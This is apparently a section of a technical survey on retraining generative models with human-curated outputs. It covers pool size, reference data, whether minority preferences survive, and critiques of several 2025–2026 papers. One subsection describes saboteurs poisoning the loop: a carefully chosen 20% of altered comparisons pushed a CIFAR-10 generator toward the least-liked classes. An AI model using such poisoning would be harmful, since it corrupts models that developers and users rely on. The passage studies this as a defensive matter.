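In a pool of two, at most one A competes with one B. The person is as likely to love that A as to hate it, so A wins half the time and its share doesn't change. A larger pool usually contains several copies of A, each with its own noise, and people pick the copies that happened to get high scores.

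Pool size can even decide which output wins. If people prefer B by a small margin, 0.5 on average, B wins 59% of direct comparisons and takes over completely when pools contain two outputs. With an unlimited pool, A takes over instead, because it still has the higher $Q$ and its odds grow by a factor of 1.65 each round. The average $Q$ therefore falls as the model converges to B with pools of two, so the finite-pool theorem without reference data needs its same-noise assumption.

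Zhao and colleagues use "superalignment" for a loop that keeps the average $Q$ above its starting value and changes only slightly when the reward has small errors. They show that loops with enough reference data qualify. In the example where people prefer B by 0.5, an unlimited pool with half reference data also qualifies, and it settles at 61% A. If A is worth 0 on average and B is worth 0.5, average utility falls from 0.25 to 0.19, even though the model has converged, is stable and has improved by the paper's measure.

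### A loop that never settles

Zhao and colleagues ask whether noise that differs between outputs could stop a finite-pool loop from converging, and suspect that it could if the differences were large enough. Three outputs and pools of two are enough to show that it can. Suppose people's scores for each output take one of three values with equal probability:

| Output | Possible scores | Average |
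|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40 or 90 | 50 |
| B | 10, 60 or 80 | 50 |
| C | 30, 50 or 70 | 50 |

The scores are so far apart that people practically always pick the higher one. A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. (Puzzle books use the same numbers for sets of nontransitive dice.)

Without reference data, the model circles from A to C to B and back, much as self-play did in the previous section. Each round multiplies each output's share by twice its win rate against the current model. The three multipliers always average 1, so their product is below 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the three shares therefore falls every round. Since that product is largest when each output has a third, the model moves away from equal shares in widening circles. Near equal shares, one lap takes about 100 rounds. The model can't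 settle on a single output either, because the share of the output that beats it would start growing.

Adding reference data stops this. If 1% of each round's data is reference data containing the three outputs in equal numbers, the model converges to producing each one a third of the time.

With an unlimited pool, retraining would also converge, in this case to A. The rare score of 90 dominates the exponential average, so A has by far the highest $Q$.

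### What is still open

Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem that applies above the threshold still holds when noise differs between outputs, but their proof shows that it does. The argument about two nearly identical pools requires only that people pick one output from the pool by a rule that stays the same from round to round. It doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed, or even on people choosing according to a reward. The proof of the bound on reward errors doesn't assume that noise is the same for every output either. So with enough reference data, a finite-pool loop converges however much raters disagree, although its limit may still favour the wrong outputs.

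Below the threshold, no general answer is known for three or more outputs. It is also unknown how slow convergence can get at exactly $(K-1)/K$, or how the minimum amount of reference data needed depends on the pool size and on how much $Q$ varies between outputs.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, answer a small part of this while studying a different problem, in which people's preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them. As a first step they hold preferences fixed, with a single shared reward between −1 and 1 and no extra noise. They prove convergence if

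$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 2e^{2\beta}\,(2+e^{2\beta})<1$$

where $\beta$ is the sharpness of people's choices. The pool size doesn't appear in this condition. For $\beta=0.1$, it requires about 87% reference data for any pool, whereas Zhao and colleagues' threshold for pools of 20 is 95%. But at that sharpness people pick the best possible output over the worst only 55% of the time. For $\beta=1$ the required share rises above 99%, which is an improvement only for pools of more than about 138.

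When preferences drift, the condition gets stricter. At the sharpness of 5 used in Wei and colleagues' experiments, it would allow roughly one picked output in ten billion training examples. But when they trained on 10% picks and 90% real CIFAR-10 pictures, the ten classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether the simulated users started out preferring planes or cats. With no real pictures, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% when users started out preferring them. These worst-case constants are therefore a poor guide to how much reference data a developer needs.

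Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on GPT-2, a small language model, with news articles from four categories. The results followed the same pattern but fluctuated from round to round. Even when they trained the model only on equal numbers of articles from each category, it wrote some categories more often than others. All the theorems in this section assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, so they leave out this source of error.

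*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated training on comparisons, where each model's outputs supply the next round's pairs and the reference policy can also change. The paper proves that majority preferences that form a cycle can make the policy oscillate forever if the updates are large and most of the compared outputs come from the current model. It also identifies settings that guarantee convergence. These results support the worry about cycles, but they don't establish what happens when a loop trains only on the chosen outputs, because the method studied also learns from the losing ones.

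In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) let two models train on each other's outputs, with different people picking outputs for each. The pair converges if both models use enough real data. This result assumes that each model's loss has a single, strongly curved minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks. Training on more human picks improves the result for a single model with one shared reward, but with two models it can make a model fit its own users' preferences less well, because changes to one model also alter the data it gets back from the other.

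None of these papers proves what happens when several groups with different stable tastes choose among the same model's outputs. Wei and colleagues give equations for this case, with each group's preferences drifting at its own speed, but leave the analysis to future work.

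## Does the retrained model settle on one view or keep several?

The retrained model can settle on one view or keep several, depending on how the theory models people's choices. In theories with new random noise for every output in the pool, the model usually ends up with one view. If one person's taste decides the whole pool instead, a minority's favourite can survive indefinitely, provided the minority prefers it strongly enough and the pools are large enough.

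### One population, two theories

Suppose 60% of raters value output A at 3 and output B at 0, and the other 40% value B at 3 and A at 0. The pool is unlimited, there is no reference data, and the model starts by writing A and B equally often.

With Zhao and colleagues' fresh noise, each copy of A has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and each copy of B a 40% chance, regardless of who is choosing. The noise-averaged utility is $0.6e^3+0.4=12.45$ for A and $0.4e^3+0.6=8.63$ for B, so A's odds grow by a factor of 1.44 every round until B vanishes.

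Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, choose a rater type first and let that type judge the whole pool. If $a$ is A's current share, $q$ the share of raters who prefer A, and $s$ the size of everyone's preference, A's next share is

$$a_{\text{next}}=q\,\frac{a\,e^{s}}{a\,e^{s}+1-a}+(1-q)\,\frac{a}{a+(1-a)\,e^{s}}$$

| Round | A's share, fresh noise | A's share, one taste per pool |
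|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 61% |

The theories predict the same result in the first round, because the model starts evenly split, but they differ after that. Under the second theory, B's supporters pick the Bs out of a pool that is mostly A. If B ever fell to one output in 10,000, its share would grow about eightfold in the next round. Under the first theory, nobody consistently supports B, so a rare B keeps losing about 31% of its share each round.

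Drawing fresh noise for each output makes most sense if a different visitor scores each one, as on a website with upvotes. Using one taste to score the whole pool is closer to Midjourney, where a single user judges all four images.

Fresh noise also makes the result depend on how the two groups' scales are aligned. If B's supporters valued both outputs 1 unit higher, B would win under fresh noise. Under the other theory, the result would stay the same, because each person compares outputs only on their own scale.

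### How strong must the disagreement be?

The 61% comes from a short calculation. If the model settles while still writing both outputs, neither share is growing. Write $u=q/(a\,e^s+1-a)$ and $v=(1-q)/(a+(1-a)e^s)$. A's share stays constant if $e^s u+v=1$, and B's does if $u+e^s v=1$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $u=v$, so both equal $1/(1+e^s)$. Putting that back into the definition of $u$ gives

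$$a=\frac{q\,e^{s}-(1-q)}{e^{s}-1}$$

For $q=0.6$ and $s=3$, this is $(12.05-0.4)/19.09=0.61$, which leaves 39% for B.

B's share is positive only if $s>\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, a threshold of 0.41 for a 60–40 split. Below that, A takes over completely. This means the minority's output survives only if its supporters, choosing between one A and one B, would pick B with a probability greater than the majority's share of the population. They must pick B more than 60% of the time with a 60–40 split, and more than 90% with a 90–10 split.

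| Size of preference, $s$ | B's share, 60–40 split | B's share, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 28% | 0% |
| 2 | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 9% |

So the retrained model settles on one view unless raters disagree strongly. Raters with weak preferences lose little when this happens, but the model can also drop an option that a minority clearly prefers. If a tenth of raters prefer B by 2 units, enough to pick it 88% of the time, the model still stops producing B altogether.

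### Small pools remove minorities

The same 60–40 population with preferences of 3 units gives very different results for small pools:

| Outputs in the pool | B's final share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 30% |
| Unlimited | 39% |

When each pool has two outputs, only the win rate matters. A wins 59% of the pairs containing one of each, so its share rises until B is gone. Fresh noise gives exactly the same result in this example. The usual RLHF format, which shows two outputs side by side, is therefore the worst one for keeping a minority's favourite in a retraining loop.

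When preferences are very strong, B's supporters pick it whenever they see it, and the other raters never do. If B is rare, the chance that a pool of $K$ contains it is about $K$ times its share. B's share is therefore multiplied by about $K(1-q)$, where $1-q$ is the fraction of raters who support B, and it recovers only if that fraction is more than $1/K$. With Midjourney's four images, B needs the support of more than a quarter of raters.

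### Extending the result to many outputs

A real model writes many different outputs, so Falahati and colleagues group them. Each type's "basin" contains the outputs within $\varepsilon$ of that type's highest reward. They assume that:

- rewards are bounded, the two basins don't overlap, and the starting model writes some outputs from each;
- outputs outside both basins lose at least a fixed fraction of their share every round;
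- each type's reward in the other type's basin is at least $\Delta-\varepsilon$ below its own maximum, where $\Delta$ can differ between types.

The second assumption makes everything outside the basins disappear. What remains is the split between them, which depends on "leakage", meaning how often a rater of one type picks from the other type's basin. The leakage factor is $\kappa_i=e^{-(\Delta_i-2\varepsilon)}$ for type $i$. If the first basin's share settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value satisfies

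$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\;\le\;a\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

In the 60–40 example, both factors are $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so A's share must be between 58% and 63%. As leakage goes to zero, the bounds converge to $q$. By a separate lemma, neither basin disappears if $\kappa_1<q<1-\kappa_2$. For a 60–40 split, this condition requires a preference of at least 0.92, but B's basin survives at any preference from 0.41 up.

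These results leave a gap, because they don't show that the split settles at all. In principle it could wander between the bounds forever. For unlimited pools and a finite set of outputs, a known algorithm fills the gap. Take the quantity

$$F(p)=\sum_i q_i\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\,r_i(x)}\big]$$

where $q_i$ is the share of type $i$. Jensen's inequality shows that every round of retraining raises $F$ by at least the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. The update is in fact the expectation-maximisation algorithm that statisticians use to estimate the proportions in a mixture, and $F$ has no false peaks where it could get stuck. The model therefore converges to the highest value of $F$ among the outputs it could write at the start, for any number of types and without any assumption about basins.

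With fresh noise, the loop maximises $\sum_i q_i\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r_i}]$, a weighted average of the same expectations without the logarithm. This average is highest when the model produces only the output with the highest $Q$. The logarithm changes this because it falls steeply as any group's expectation approaches zero.

### Is the mixture a fair bargain?

Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit as a bargain between the groups. In the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they'd get without an agreement. Here, a group without an agreement gets a model that writes only the other group's favourites. If the model writes from the first basin with probability $\alpha$, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are what each group gains from having its own basin instead of the other's, the weighted product is

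$$(\alpha g_1)^{q}\,\big((1-\alpha)g_2\big)^{1-q}$$

This is largest at $\alpha=q$, which is also where the loop settles when leakage vanishes and each type's reward is constant within each basin.

The mathematics is right, but it is weak evidence of fairness. The gains factor out, so the answer would still be $q$ if one group had a hundred times as much at stake. More importantly, the calculation allows only mixtures of the two favourites. Suppose everybody values a third output, C, at 2. The 61–39 mixture gives A's supporters 1.83 on average and B's supporters 1.17, so everyone would be better off if the model always wrote C.

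The loop removes C anyway. Near the limit, C's share shrinks by about 30% per round. People choose in proportion to $e^r$, which is about 20 for a favourite and only 7 for C, so in a large pool they nearly always find something they like better. An output that both types value equally survives only if it is worth more than $\ln\big((1+e^3)/2\big)=2.36$ out of 3. Falahati and colleagues say that a compromise needs its own basin if it gains share. C loses share, so under their theorem it counts as background, which the loop removes.

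### Tests on clusters, pictures and text

Their first test used points in a plane, with one preference for points near (2, 2) and another for points near (8, 8). With both preferences active, the model kept a cluster near each centre for 50 rounds, and the clusters' sizes tracked $q$. With only one preference, the model collapsed. From round ten on, the researchers fixed the model's number of clusters at two, the same as the number of preferences.

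When the centres were moved closer together, to a distance of around 2, the two clusters merged into a compromise between them. This roughly fits the theory for an unlimited pool, in which a single balanced cluster at the midpoint is stable up to a distance of about 1.4 for rewards of this shape.

In the second test, the researchers retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds. Each preference favoured one class of picture, as judged by a classifier. They measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if all pictures belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The last column converts entropy into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy.

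| Preferences | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 80–20 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Two, split 70–30 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 60–40 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50–50 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five, equally common | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Balanced preferences clearly prevented collapse. Two equally common classes would give an entropy of only 0.69, so the classifier was still assigning some pictures to other classes after 25 rounds. The generated pictures became more like real ones on a standard measure as preferences were added. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the real pictures cover ten classes.

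The 70–30 row doesn't fit the claim that the final mixture follows $q$. With strong preferences and an unlimited pool, the minority class should keep nearly 30% of the output, which gives an entropy of about 0.61, but it almost disappeared. Small pools could explain this, because pools of three eliminate a 30% minority but not a 40% one. Weak preferences or errors in training the generator could also explain it.

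The GPT-2 test used two target lengths and reduced the reward by 1 for every word above or below the target. Over 20 rounds, the spread of lengths stayed wider when the targets were further apart. That fits the theory, but a wide spread could come from one broad group of lengths as easily as from two separate ones. The test also added new text to the old training pool instead of replacing the pool, which by itself slows collapse.

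A test closer to RLHF retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on replies picked by a helpfulness model or a safety classifier. Using only one of these improved its score and worsened the other's. Alternating between them kept both scores competitive and made the replies less repetitive, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47–49% under a single objective. The test shows that alternating two objectives works, but it involved no human raters, so it gives little evidence of how far apart real groups of raters are.

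### When two parties choose in turn

In the loops above, each pick needs one enthusiastic person. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop where outputs pass through two hands. The model's owner picks outputs to train the next model, the public picks from what that model writes, and the public's picks join the dataset. The paper describes three regimes:

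| Favourites of owner and public | Where the model is said to settle |
|---|---|
| The same | the shared favourites |
| Partly the same | only the shared favourites |
| Entirely different | the owner's favourites, narrowed to those the public likes best |

It attributes the last result to the owner's "first-mover advantage". In an unlimited pool, however, moving first gives no advantage. The owner's selection multiplies each output's share by $e^{r_O}$ and the public's by $e^{r_P}$, apart from constants that make the shares add up to 1. If both selections feed into the next model, the result of a full round is

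$$p_{\text{next}}(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\,r_O(x)+r_P(x)}$$

and the order makes no difference. The model converges to the output with the highest total reward. Say the owner values A at 3 and B at 0, while the public values A at 0 and B at 5. B's odds then grow by a factor of 7.4 every round, whoever goes first, although the owner's favourite is A.

The owner's advantage comes from a different assumption in the paper, which sets the next model equal to the distribution of the owner's picks. The public's picks go into the dataset but never appear in the equation for the model. Taken literally, this means the public could neither narrow the owner's favourites nor remove the ones it dislikes, so the second and third regimes would both be wrong. If the public's picks do count, the second regime is right and the third is wrong.

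Falahati and colleagues report simulations in which the owner came out ahead. In one, the owner and the public preferred separate circles in a plane, and the model ended up in the owner's circle. But the owner filtered more strictly, picking 100 points from a dataset that began with 1,000, while the public picked 50 from 200 new ones. That difference could produce the same advantage even if the order of selection had no effect. In a GPT-2 version, the public wanted five or six words and the model settled at about four. The paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four words could be either what the owner wanted or a compromise.

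The paper's main theorem is an impossibility result. If the favourites of owner and public differ, it says, no recursive curation based on Bradley-Terry choices can do all three of the following:

- keep some outputs that only the owner favours and some that only the public favours;
- treat the two parties symmetrically;
- reach the same limit from any starting model that can write everything.

The theorem is too broad as stated, and the same researchers' other loop is a counterexample. In that loop, a fair coin toss before each pick decides whether the owner or the public judges the whole pool. If the owner prefers one of two outputs as strongly as the public prefers the other, the loop with an unlimited pool settles at 50–50 from any start that includes both outputs, and swapping the parties changes nothing. All three conditions hold, so the theorem can apply at most to loops in which every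 output has to get past both parties.

The paper's conclusion that neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences also fails once both selections count. In the A and B example, an owner who acted as if A were worth 6 instead of 3 would make A win.

### Minorities and saboteurs look alike

A group that picks what most people dislike may be sincere, or it may be trying to ruin the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study saboteurs hired by a rival company. They use the same equations as for two rater types, with honest users as one type and saboteurs as the other.

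Let $\varphi$ be the saboteurs' share of picks, $R=e^{r}$ the exponential of the honest users' reward, and $S$ the same for the reward the saboteurs act on. For an unlimited pool, the average of $R$ changes in one round by exactly

$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]}$$

The first term is never negative. The second is positive if the saboteurs tend to pick things honest users also like, and the model then keeps improving. If the saboteurs systematically pick the opposite of what honest users like, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. Wei and Zhang prove bounds of this form for finite pools.

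By the earlier formula, if 20% of users are saboteurs whose preferences are exactly opposite to the honest users', and both groups' preferences have strength 3, the output that honest users dislike ends up as 17% of what the model writes. The model keeps producing the saboteurs' picks for the same reason that it keeps producing a sincere minority's. Pools of two would exclude both groups' picks. Wei and Zhang raise the same problem with filtering out suspicious raters, which may remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

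The result in their experiments was worse than 17%. Simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes from planes, which they liked best, down to trucks. After the researchers changed a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons, the retrained generator produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least-liked classes. Changing a random 20% did much less damage. The result was probably worse than 17% because a reward model fitted to the comparisons made the picks, so the altered comparisons could influence every pick instead of only a fifth of them.

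Adding real pictures pulled the classes back towards their proportions in the real data, where planes are no more common than trucks, so it didn't restore what users wanted. Reference mixing can limit the damage from saboteurs, but it does so by weakening everyone's influence on the model.

### When tastes follow the model

Everything so far holds people's preferences fixed, whereas Wei and colleagues let them drift towards the model's output. If $w$ lists how much people care about each feature, and $m$ is the average of those features across the new model's outputs, then

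$$w_{\text{next}}=(1-\delta)\,w+\delta\,m$$

where $\delta$ is the speed of the drift. Without reference data, any output can be the end point, with the model writing only that output and people's tastes matching it. Which one wins depends on the start. In the CIFAR-10 runs, starting with users who preferred cats instead of planes gave a generator of cats.

Wei and colleagues describe this as an initial advantage that grows until one output dominates. The theorem applies only when that output makes up more than three-quarters of what the model writes at the start, so the experiments are better evidence that a small advantage can be enough. In the experiments, faster drift also slowed the collapse at first. With $\delta=0.3$ instead of 0.01, tastes quickly moved towards the model's output, which was still balanced, and this weakened the preference for planes. Tastes then shifted towards planes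 as these became more common in the output.

Drift in users' tastes makes it harder to decide whether the model ended up where people wanted. When training settles, users rate the model's one output highly, partly because the model has changed their tastes. The same model might be a poor result by the tastes they started with.

Suppose two groups in Wei and colleagues' equations see the same outputs and drift at the same speed. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the difference between their tastes is multiplied by $1-\delta$ every round. At $\delta=0.01$, it halves about every 69 rounds. As this difference fades, so do the strong opposing preferences that kept B from disappearing in the 60–40 example. A loop that holds several views for a while would then end up with one, apart from exact ties. This assumes that nothing outside the model shapes people's tastes, which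 is unlikely for religion or politics and more plausible for the style of a generated picture.

Reference data can help a retrained model keep producing several kinds of output, but the result depends on which data a developer adds as well as how much. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output when users preferred planes. When half of each round's training data was an even mix of real pictures, all four classes were below 8% after 20 rounds. When only a third was real pictures, nearly all of them showing those four classes, each class stayed above 8%. The second mix cost about 7% more because the researchers had assumed that pictures of those four classes were more expensive to collect.
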